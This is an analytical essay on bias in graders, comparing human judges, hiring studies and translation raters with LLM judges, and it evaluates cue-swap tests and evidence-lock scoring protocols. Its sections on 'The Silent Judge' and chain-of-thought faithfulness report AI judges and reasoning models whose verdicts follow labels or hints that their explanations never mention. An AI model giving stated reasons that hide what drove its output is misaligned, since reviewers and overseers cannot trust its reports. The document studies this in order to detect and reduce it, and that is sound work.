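Both judges give polish the same weight, but the judge in the bottom row loses only a quarter as much accuracy to it as the judge in the top row, because it has found such strong evidence of the error that polish rarely outweighs it. This could explain Jayarao and colleagues' results, since thinking greatly improved the judge's accuracy on the kinds of questions they used to test for verbosity bias.

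The distinction matters little for a company whose answers all resemble the test items, because the verdicts really are better. It matters when the same judge grades harder answers. If a proof is too difficult for the judge to check, reasoning adds little to the weight it puts on correctness, and the judge behaves as it does in the top row. A company should therefore run cue-swap tests, with and without reasoning, on items that its judge finds hard.

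## Whether stated reasons match what drove the verdict

Suppose a grader picks a neatly formatted answer and writes that it is "accurate and complete". That may be true, and a good reason to pick it. But the grader might have written the same words after picking the answer for its headings, because almost every answer has some merit that a grader can name.

How much the comment reveals about its cause depends on how often graders would write it in each case. In this invented example, presentation decides 30% of verdicts and substance decides the rest. Graders cite accuracy in 90% of the verdicts that substance decided and in 80% of those that presentation decided. After reading a comment about accuracy, a reviewer should put the chance that presentation decided the verdict at

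(0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24/0.87 ≈ 28%.

The comment lowers the reviewer's estimate by only two points. A comment that praises the formatting would change the estimate much more. If graders write such a comment on 10% of the verdicts that presentation decided and on 1% of the others, seeing one raises the estimate from 30% to 81%. But the reviewer would see such comments on fewer than four of every hundred verdicts, even though presentation decided thirty of them.

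The grader may sincerely believe the reasons she gives. The headings decided her verdict if she would have chosen differently without them, but she never saw the response without headings. Like the women who explained their taste in posters, she may be writing down whatever reasons come to mind.

### Federal judges and an unlikable general

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, compared the reasons judges wrote with what had apparently influenced their decisions. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had sent weapons and other supplies to an armed group in a neighboring country, knowing it was committing atrocities. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding and abetting if he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes.

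Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A general's attitude after the war may affect his sentence, but it has no bearing on whether he committed a crime. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same court, one supporting the general's argument and the other rejecting it. Neither decision was strictly binding.

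The judges upheld the conviction in 13 of 15 cases (87%) when the general was Vuković and in 7 of 17 (41%) when he was Horvat. The earlier decision had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the general's character.

The *Online Appendix* to the study reproduces everything the judges wrote. Twenty of the 32 discussed the earlier decision, which had no measurable effect on their verdicts. Only one mentioned the general's attitude, which apparently had a large effect, and that judge upheld Horvat's conviction despite his remorse.

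Individual opinions show little sign of this. All seven judges who had Vuković's case and the decision against the general upheld Vuković's conviction, and one called that decision "persuasive and authoritative". Some of the judges who had Horvat's case and the same decision found ways around it. One treated the question as still open. Another accepted the decision but ruled that Horvat's help had not contributed enough to the crimes, although his own lawyers had argued only about specific direction. Both arguments may be sincere. The evidence of bias is the difference between the two groups, so nobody can tell which individual judges were influenced by sympathy.

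Sympathy probably sways judges less than the 2016 experiment suggests. The experiment had so few judges that the 95% confidence interval for its 45-point gap runs from roughly 16 to 75 points. Three judges also seem to have pressed the wrong button, since their reasons support the opposite verdict, and correcting those entries narrows the gap to 40 points. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, later reported on 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the original Americans, and found a gap of only nine points between the two generals (*p* = .06). Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them.

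The mismatch over earlier decisions has held up better. In the seven-country study, judges upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often when they were given the decision most favorable to the general than when they were given the one against him (*p* = .16). Among judges who discussed the decision in their reasons, the difference was 11 points (*p* = .14). When a judge cited a decision, that was therefore weak evidence that a different decision would have changed the verdict.

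### Ways to defend a verdict

A grader who prefers an answer for a bad reason can usually find several respectable arguments for it. Liu and Li list the techniques that Chinese judges used to defend biased decisions. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome, manipulated the question of whether a law applied, asserted or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

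Most of these have counterparts in grading. If a rubric asks for a "complete" solution without defining the word, a grader can interpret it generously for one answer and strictly for another. She can decide that a criterion about showing every step doesn't apply to an easy question, write that a mistake in line three didn't affect the conclusion, or read an ambiguous line as a valid step. None of these judgments is wrong in itself, but they become a problem when she makes them only for answers she already likes.

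People can also change how much a criterion counts. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reported six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. In one, participants chose between a candidate with more education and one with more experience. The researchers randomly varied which candidate was a man and which was a woman, and most participants chose the man. They usually gave education as the reason for their choice, but when the woman was better educated, they cited experience.

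Each explanation would satisfy a reviewer who read it alone, since education and experience are both sensible criteria. The bias shows only when someone compares explanations across the two versions. A company could test its graders the same way by giving some of them pairs where the formatted answer is longer and others pairs where it is shorter. If graders praise the formatted answer for thoroughness in the first set and for concision in the second, they are probably choosing the criterion to fit the answer.

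Norton and his coauthors argue that such justifications make decisions look unbiased to the people who make them as well as to others. A later study, *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), found that participants' justifications arose while they were evaluating the candidates, and not only afterwards as a strategy. Writing reasons before the verdict may reduce bias, as Liu found with the bribe case, but it can't guarantee that the reasons came before the preference.

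### Labels that two model judges never mentioned

Researchers can test model judges more directly, because they can change one sentence in a prompt, run the judge again and compare the explanations. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from a Reddit forum, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. The judges picked the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason.

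The researchers added an invented label for each text beneath each pair. Each label attributed its text to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. In one run, the first text in every pair had one label and the second had the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

The paper defines the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that flip after the swap, but it reports the net change in how often the grader picks the first explanation. GPT-4o picked that explanation in 72% of pairs when its label gave the date as 2025 and in 42% when the label gave 1950, so the reported shift is 30 points. The shift would also be 30 points if 35% of verdicts had moved toward the newer date and 5% had moved away from it, although 40% would have flipped. The reported rate is therefore the smallest share of verdicts that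 could have flipped.

The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that cite the label as a reason for the verdict. The table shows verdict shifts in percentage points. A positive number means the judge favored texts with the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
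| Expert or unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The cue acknowledgment rate was zero in every case. The judges justified their verdicts with qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

If the date decided about 30 verdicts in 100, a judge that reported its reasons accurately would have mentioned it in about 30 explanations in 100. GPT-4o gave 200 explanations across the two runs with dates on the ELI5 pairs, and none mentioned the date, which chance can't plausibly explain.

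However, the prompt made the omission more likely. The judge had to give the number of the better text first and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better". In this verdict-first procedure, the explanation can't have influenced the choice. The wording also calls for the merits of the chosen text, and a 2025 date is hardly a merit in a short story. A judge might mention the label more often if asked what had influenced its choice. The experiment shows that explanations of this kind leave out the label, and many companies collect explanations in much the same way.

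Some of the labels may also be relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, and an expert is more likely than a stranger to be right. A judge that gave weight to such labels would not necessarily be biased. But if its explanation omitted the label, it would still mislead a reviewer, who would have no chance to object that the label was false.

Many of the smaller shifts could be noise. With 100 pairs in each run, a shift has a standard error of about seven points if we treat the two runs as independent. The 30-point shift is more than four times that, but chance could easily produce a shift of four or five points. The runs are not independent, because they used the same pairs, and a better test would compare the number of flips in each direction, which the paper does not report. But even if every flip went the same way, a five-point shift would not pass the usual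 5% threshold (*p* = .06). Seven of the 17 shifts are five points or smaller, including all four that compare a language model with an unknown source. The evidence that judges rank experts above unknown sources is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rank language models above unknown sources.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. When the judges compared ELI5 explanations, the date did appear often in the reasons given by two of them, in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's and 57% of Qwen 3 235B's. Both still relied on the date, which shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points respectively.

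On stories, the same two judges mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their reasons, while their verdicts shifted by 31 and 29 points. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift in the comparison of dates, 71 points on stories, and never mentioned the date. If a judge's stated reasons reflect what drove its verdicts on one kind of material, a company therefore has little reason to expect the same on another. All of these judges are well behind today's best models, and newer ones may behave differently.

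### Reasoning that leaves out its own cause

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can also omit something that influenced the verdict. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *The Silent Judge* cites several earlier studies of faithfulness in chain-of-thought, all about answering questions rather than grading. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when something in a prompt biased a model toward an answer, its chain-of-thought justified that answer without revealing the bias.

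Later models write much longer reasoning, but it still doesn't always match what drove their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by putting the correct answer into prompts as a hint. The models often followed the hint, but their chain-of-thought rarely acknowledged it. Also in 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found explanations containing reasoning the model had not used to reach its answer.

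Such reasoning can affect the verdict. For the invented judge that scored a neatly formatted proof containing a division by zero, the reasoning largely determined the score. But the headings made the judge twice as likely to praise the organization, and that influence might not appear in its reasoning.

A researcher could edit the judge's reasoning, replacing the praise with a sentence about the division by zero. If the score then fell, that would show that the score depends on the reasoning, but not why the judge wrote the praise. To test whether presentation bias led to the praise, the researcher has to change the headings and let the judge reason again from the beginning.

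Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, make a similar argument. They call a judge's systematic tendency to rationalize its verdicts *rationalization bias*. Nobody can observe everything that influences a judge, so they propose testing for *cue invariance*. If *X* stands for the texts, *C* for a cue such as a label, and *v* for the verdict, a judge's verdicts are cue-invariant when

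P(*v* | *X*, *C*) = P(*v* | *X*).

The probability of each verdict should stay the same in a cue-swap test. Similarly, the explanation should not change when someone attaches a false label.

Passing this test for one cue doesn't show whether a judge would pass it for another, so a judge that ignores dates may still favor bold text. Passing also doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, since a judge could ignore every label, always choose the longer answer and praise that answer's accuracy.

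### How an argument changes its reader's mind

Reading a grader's explanation can change what a reviewer thinks of the answer, so the reviewer may not notice when the explanation doesn't justify the verdict. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 questions from two tests of common sense. For each question, they took the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write separate arguments for and against the plausibility of each.

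One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom". The argument for it was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one. Neither argument added evidence about the person in the question.

People rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one argument or both. The researchers compared these ratings with those from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. They also asked 17 language models for ratings. The table shows the average change for the general knowledge questions, which include the one about the radio.

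| Argument shown | Correct answer, people | Wrong answer, people | Correct answer, OpenAI models | Wrong answer, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.44 | +0.45 | +0.25 | +1.03 |
| Against the answer | −1.08 | −0.45 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| Both | −0.65 | −0.17 | −0.54 | +0.25 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible to people and, surprisingly, made correct answers seem less plausible. Palta and her coauthors suggest that arguing for something obvious can make people doubt it. If someone explains that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, for example, the reader may infer that it is only plausible.

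Together, these changes made it harder for people to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They rated correct answers 1.94 points higher than wrong ones when they saw no argument, but only 1.05 points higher when they saw a supporting argument. Showing both arguments raised the gap only to 1.46 points. Results were similar for the other set of questions, about social situations, although the overall effect of supporting arguments on ratings there fell just short of significance (*p* = .07).

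These results may not fully apply to grading. The raters judged plausibility, which is partly a matter of opinion, and GPT-4o wrote its arguments as instructed, not to explain a verdict it had reached. Someone who can run a program or check a proof may be harder to sway. But the questions needed only common sense, so the raters knew enough to judge for themselves. A reviewer who has to rely on a grader's expertise has less protection against being swayed.

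The results are also a reason not to use a second model to approve the first one's explanations. A supporting argument raised the OpenAI models' ratings of wrong answers by more than twice as much as it raised people's. The increase for models from other developers was almost as large (+0.92). It is safer for the reviewer, whether a person or a model, to record a verdict on the answers before reading the grader's explanation.

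### What an audit can catch

Reading explanations is still worthwhile because it can reveal some faults. A reviewer can check whether a claim is true, as with the judge that approved a false statement about where "laughter" comes in the alphabet, and whether a quotation appears in the answer it supposedly came from. She can also check whether the reasons support the verdict, which would have exposed the three federal judges' apparent slips. Finally, she can point out when a grader openly rewards a feature that should not count, as Gemma and Qwen did with the date.

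Detecting an influence that the grader leaves out of its stated reasons, like the date in GPT-4o's verdicts, requires a cue-swap test. The test reveals less about people than about models. People remember pairs they have already graded, so a company usually has to give the two versions to different graders. It then learns how much the cue matters on average but not which verdicts the cue changed, just as Spamann and Klöhn could not say which judges had sympathized with Horvat. A model judge without memory can grade both versions. The company can run each version several times to allow for random changes, then identify the pairs whose verdicts follow the cue.

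The explanations for those pairs are worth reading closely. Suppose a judge writes that one answer wins because it is more complete, and then, after someone swaps the labels, that the other wins because it is clearer. Both comments may be true, but neither explains why the verdict changed, because the answers stayed the same.

A company can swap only the cues it thinks of, but even incomplete explanations can help it find others. If a judge keeps praising an answer's "professional tone", tone is an obvious cue to test next.

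## Recording evidence before scoring

Some grading procedures are designed to make the verdict follow from the stated reasons. The grader may have to commit to criteria in advance or cite specific evidence, or someone else may compute the score from what the grader recorded.

### Choosing the criteria before the candidate

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies in which participants assigned men and women to jobs associated with one sex. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than seeing different strengths in the men and women. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

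A grader can do the same even when her scores are honest. Suppose she scores two answers from 1 to 5 on completeness and concision, then decides how much each criterion counts. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Completeness | Concision | Total if completeness counts 70% | Total if completeness counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

A grader who chooses the weights after reading both answers can make either one win, even if every score is accurate. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, but the grader still sees an answer's headings while deciding whether it deserves a 5 or a 3 for completeness. An employer can hide an applicant's sex until the criteria are settled. A company can also settle its criteria before graders open the first answer, but it can't hide an answer's length or tone while they score it.

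### A rubric for a seven-year-old's weekend

In an experiment described in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (2021), David Quinn tested whether specific criteria reduce bias. He showed 1,549 American teachers a short handwritten account of a weekend, supposedly by a second-grade boy. Its two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one, suggesting that the boy was Black, and Connor in the other, suggesting that he was white.

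The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-step scale from far below to far above grade level, with no criteria. About 35% of those who read about Connor placed it at grade level or higher, compared with 30% of those who read about Dashawn, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding. On the next screen, the teachers rated the same text with a rubric that described four levels of recounting an event. About 37% of each group chose one of the top two levels.

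The rubric always came second, had four steps instead of seven and covered a narrower question, so any of these could have contributed to the change. The study also used only one piece of writing. The equal percentages under the rubric don't rule out a remaining gap of four points, because each gap has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points if each version went to about half the teachers.

The rubric's wording also matters for grading AI answers. Its second-highest level required the writer to recount an event "with some detail", which a writer can easily add by padding. A rubric like this might stop graders from responding to a name but make them respond more to length.

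### Adding up marked errors

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for evaluating translations, raters highlight each error and record its type and severity. A formula then calculates the score from these records, so raters never choose one themselves.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave a major error 5 penalty points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage too garbled to identify individual errors received 25. A translation with one serious mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma therefore scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, and a perfect one scores 0. The formula gives no credit for merits, so a confident tone can't offset the penalties.

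The researchers applied the method to translations from the 2020 evaluation by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. People produced three of the ten translations into German. Linguists created one of these three by rephrasing an existing translation as much as they could, and the result was correct but less literal. The table compares it with the other two human translations and with the machine translation that had the lowest penalty.

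| Translation | Original WMT rank out of 10 | Crowd workers' score, 0 to 6 | Professionals' score, 0 to 6 | Professionals' MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human, A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human, rephrased | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation under MQM | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |

The original raters put the rephrased translation last, while professionals who marked errors put it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters who must justify their ratings by marking errors are less likely to penalize unusual wording. But a separate group of professionals, who only gave scores, ranked the three human translations in the same order, so most of the change in rank seems to come from using professionals. The two professional groups agreed less on individual passages, where their ratings correlated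 at only about 0.5.

### Raters who mark errors and then choose a score

Most current translation evaluations still have raters mark errors but no longer use a formula to calculate the score from those marks. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), professional annotators used MQM for only two language pairs. For the rest they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark major and minor errors and then give their own score from 0 to 100. WMT (2025) describes this score as an assessment "primed by the act of annotating precise error spans".

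For its latest round, WMT (2026) adopted a contrastive version, cESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side but still choose the scores themselves. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in that round.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on English-to-Japanese translations. When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points. They also marked fewer errors in the same translations, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so some of the agreement may come from overlooking the same mistakes.

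*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice between a free score and a formula matters. The team collected scores and error annotations for seven machine translations and one human translation from English into Russian, and compared three groups of raters. The last two columns give the human translation's rank among the eight.

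| Raters | Median minutes per passage | Errors marked per passage | Rank by raters' own scores | Rank by marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT raters | 0.57 | 0.65 | 3 | 1 |
| In-house raters | 2.46 | 3.34 | 3 | 4 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 | 4.66 | 1 | 3 |

The professional translators gave the human translation the highest average score, but by only 0.07 points on a 100-point scale. It came third when ranked by the errors the same translators had marked. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators while still sounding less natural. Graders who choose a score freely can include that overall impression. This is reasonable for a translation, which should read well, but a grader of proofs with the same freedom can reward polish even after recording every error correctly.

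A formula has a different weakness, since it counts only the errors that graders mark. The in-house raters marked five times as many errors as the original WMT raters, under nearly the same instructions. If a grader skims a tidy but invalid proof and marks nothing, the formula gives the proof a perfect score, and a reviewer sees no errors in the record.

### Quoting, locking and scoring

Tapwal and colleagues designed *Proof-Before-Preference*, an evidence lock for model judges that compare two summaries of a document. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It must support every note with a quotation from the document or the summaries, and it may not yet give a score or a verdict. After the procedure locks the notes, the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. It then adds up the scores with equal weights,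 ranks the summaries and justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

In an invented example, the document reads, "The council will close Mill Street bridge for six weeks from 3 May to replace two cracked beams. Buses will use Station Road." The plain summary is "Bridge shuts for six weeks from 3 May, council to replace two beams. Buses go via Station Road." The polished summary is "In a decisive step for public safety, the council will rebuild Mill Street bridge, closing it for six weeks from 3 May."

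| Criterion | Note on the plain summary | Score | Note on the polished summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "replace two beams" matches the document | 5 | "rebuild" conflicts with "replace two cracked beams" | 2 |
| Completeness | "Buses go via Station Road" covers the detour | 5 | Omits "Buses will use Station Road" | 3 |
| Conciseness | "shuts for six weeks" wastes no words | 5 | "In a decisive step for public safety" adds nothing | 3 |
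| Fluency | "council to replace" is abrupt | 3 | "closing it for six weeks" reads smoothly | 5 |
| Total | | 18 | | 13 |

Suppose someone now tells the judge that an expert wrote the polished summary. A judge who can score freely could decide that the summary captures the significance of the work, but one who must score only from the notes has nothing new to score, so the totals stay at 18 and 13.

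If the lock works perfectly, the verdict depends only on the notes. With *n* for the notes and, as before, *X* for the texts, *C* for a cue and *v* for the verdict, we get

P(*v* | *X*, *C*) = Σₙ P(*n* | *X*, *C*) P(*v* | *n*).

The cue can then affect the verdict only by changing the notes. If the notes are also independent of the cue, the judge's verdicts are cue-invariant.

The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print guarantees neither condition. It shows the labels beside the summaries, so the labels could affect the judge's notes. It also leaves both visible during scoring and relies on an instruction to score from the notes alone. Developers could make the separation stricter by removing the labels and sending only the notes to a fresh run of the model for scoring. Labels and headings that the run never received couldn't affect its scores, but the run also couldn't detect an error missing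 from the notes.

### Five ways to label a pair

Cue invariance covers explanations as well as verdicts. If φ(*e*) is some measurable property of the explanation *e*, such as how closely its wording fits a label, its average should not depend on the cue:

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*].

To test both requirements, Tapwal and colleagues showed judges the same pairs under five conditions. In the *blind* condition, the summaries had no labels. In the *true* condition, the first summary was labeled as the work of a language model and the second as the work of an older method that copies sentences from the document. They swapped these labels in the *flip* condition and replaced them with credible badges that carried no information in the *placebo* condition. In the *reveal-after* condition, the judge gave a verdict with the flipped labels and then saw the true ones.

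In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. The paraphrasing kept the summaries nearly equal in quality. Two people checked the same 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The researchers compared the locked procedure with a plain prompt, which asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and with a criterion prompt, which also listed the four criteria. The table shows how often each judge chose the first summary in 1,000 pairs, before and after that summary received the language model label.

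| Judge | Plain prompt | Criterion prompt | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

Labels changed hundreds of verdicts under the first two prompts but almost none under the third. The placebo badges also had large effects. With the plain prompt, four judges chose the first summary more often, while Qwen chose the second 770 times.

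In the reveal-after condition, judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the plain prompt and 76% to 82% with the criterion prompt. With locked notes, they revised 5% to 22%. That is a large improvement, but a judge that scored from unchanged notes would have revised no verdicts. Gemma had the highest rate, 22%, or 220 pairs. With flipped labels it had picked a winner in only 77 pairs, so if it behaved the same way here, at least 143 of its revisions turned a tie into a preference. Either the lock leaked or the judge wrote new notes after it saw the new labels.

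The experiment also had no condition in which judges reconsidered a verdict without new labels, so some of the revisions may have come from asking the judges twice.

### Trouble in the measurements

The verdict counts for flipped labels have two possible readings. With the plain prompt, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs under both true and flipped labels. If "first" means the same text each time, the labels had no effect on the verdicts. If it means whichever text had the language model label, the labels determined every verdict. Tapwal and colleagues describe the plain judges' anchoring to flipped labels as negligible in one place and strong in another.

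Their main summary statistic can also mislead. It is the share of all movement that went toward the labeled side:

toward the label ÷ (toward the label + away from it + into ties).

For Mistral with the plain prompt, true labels moved 450 verdicts in 1,000 toward the label and none in any other direction, a ratio of 1.00. For Qwen with locked notes, they moved 10 in 1,000 toward the label and 3 away, a ratio of 0.77. The two ratios look similar, although Mistral changed 45% of its verdicts and Qwen changed only 1.3%.

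The figures for explanations raise another doubt. The researchers measured how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, using (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations and runs from −1 to 1. They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 when labels changed. These imply similarities of −0.5 or lower, as if the two texts had nearly opposite meanings, which is hard to believe of two explanations for the same verdict on the same pair. Perhaps the figures are instead the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

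### Padding, confidence and a list of criteria

Two further tests used presentation cues instead of labels. In one test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. In the other, they rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. The table gives the range across the five judges. The first two columns show the shift in verdicts toward the altered summary, in percentage points, and the last two show how many explanations used language that fitted the cue.

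| Prompt | Moved by padding | Moved by confident tone | Explanations fitting the padding | Explanations fitting the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4–11 | 4–11 | 30–55% | 48–67% |
| Criterion | 9–14 | 8–14 | 48–70% | 50–70% |
| Locked notes | 0–2 | 0–2 | 15–26% | 18–26% |

Locked notes again did best, but listing criteria made the judges more susceptible than asking for a plain verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns extra credit under criteria such as fluency. Padding could similarly earn credit for completeness. Quinn's rubric described what each level required, whereas a bare list of four qualities lets a judge reward the same good impression under each one.

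However, it is unclear which criterion prompt the researchers used. They describe a judge that writes notes and scores on each criterion before its verdict, but the prompt they print only adds a sentence naming the criteria and puts the verdict before the explanation. If they ran the printed prompt, they tested a judge that had a short list of criteria and gave its verdict first. Their result would then be no reason to doubt the finding that structured reasoning often brought model judges closer to human grades in mathematics.

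That one added sentence also appears to have greatly increased the number of ties. Without labels, the plain judges never called a tie in 1,000 pairs, while the criterion judges called 710 to 840. The printed plain prompt offers "Tie" as an option, yet Tapwal and colleagues write that this judge "cannot abstain", so the prompts they ran may have differed from each other more than the printed ones do.

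They give no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. This matters less for the label results, because a percentage from 1,000 pairs has a standard error of at most 1.6 points and the differences are much larger than that. A bigger concern is that the results may not extend beyond summaries or these five open models, which have only seven to nine billion parameters and are far weaker than today's best.

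### Would a locked judge notice a real difference?

Without labels, the locked judges called 824 to 937 of 1,000 pairs ties. This is close to correct, since the two human checkers also called almost all the pairs they saw ties. But a judge that called every pair a tie would pass a cue-swap test, and so would one that always picked the first answer.

Tapwal and colleagues compared language model summaries with those from the older methods, which were plainly worse. The judges chose the language model's summary at least 970 times in 1,000. But the paper doesn't identify the prompt used for this comparison, so the result is not evidence that the locked judges can tell good from bad. The differences between the summaries were also much easier to see than one false step in a long proof.

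A better test would mix equal pairs with pairs in which one text contains a planted error. Suppose there are 100 of each, and a locked judge correctly calls 90 of the equal pairs ties. If it also finds the error in 80 of the other pairs, it gets 170 out of 200 right. If it instead calls 90 of the pairs with errors ties and gets the other 10 right, it scores 100, the same as a judge that calls every pair a tie. Labels could have equally little effect on the verdicts in both cases.

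### Accurate quotations that prove nothing

Even a quotation that passes a computer's check may not bear on the score. In the bridge example, a careless judge could support its accuracy note on the polished summary with "closing it for six weeks from 3 May". An auditor who checked only the quotations would find nothing wrong, because this one is genuine and agrees with the document, but the summary's mistake is in a different part. If the judge then gave the summary 5 for accuracy instead of 2, its total would rise from 13 to 16, the same as a plain summary that had left out the buses.

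Even relevant notes can lead to the wrong verdict, because equal weights let fluency make up for an error. If the polished summary mentioned the buses and dropped its opening phrase, it could score 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, a total of 17. An accurate but plain summary that scored 1 for fluency and 5 for everything else would total 16 and lose. Requiring a note on every criterion also records irrelevant features, and the dilution effect could give them weight. When the goal is to judge correctness, it is safer to record errors and leave fluency out of the total, as the translation formula leaves out merits.

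A strict lock on the notes makes missed errors harder to correct because it forbids a second look. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had raters review and edit earlier error marks, which came from the same rater, another rater or an automatic system. The revised marks were better, mostly because the second pass found errors that the first had missed. A grading procedure could let a second grader add errors to the notes, with quotations, before anyone computes a score. The original notes would stay unchanged, so nobody could reword them to suit the answer they preferred.
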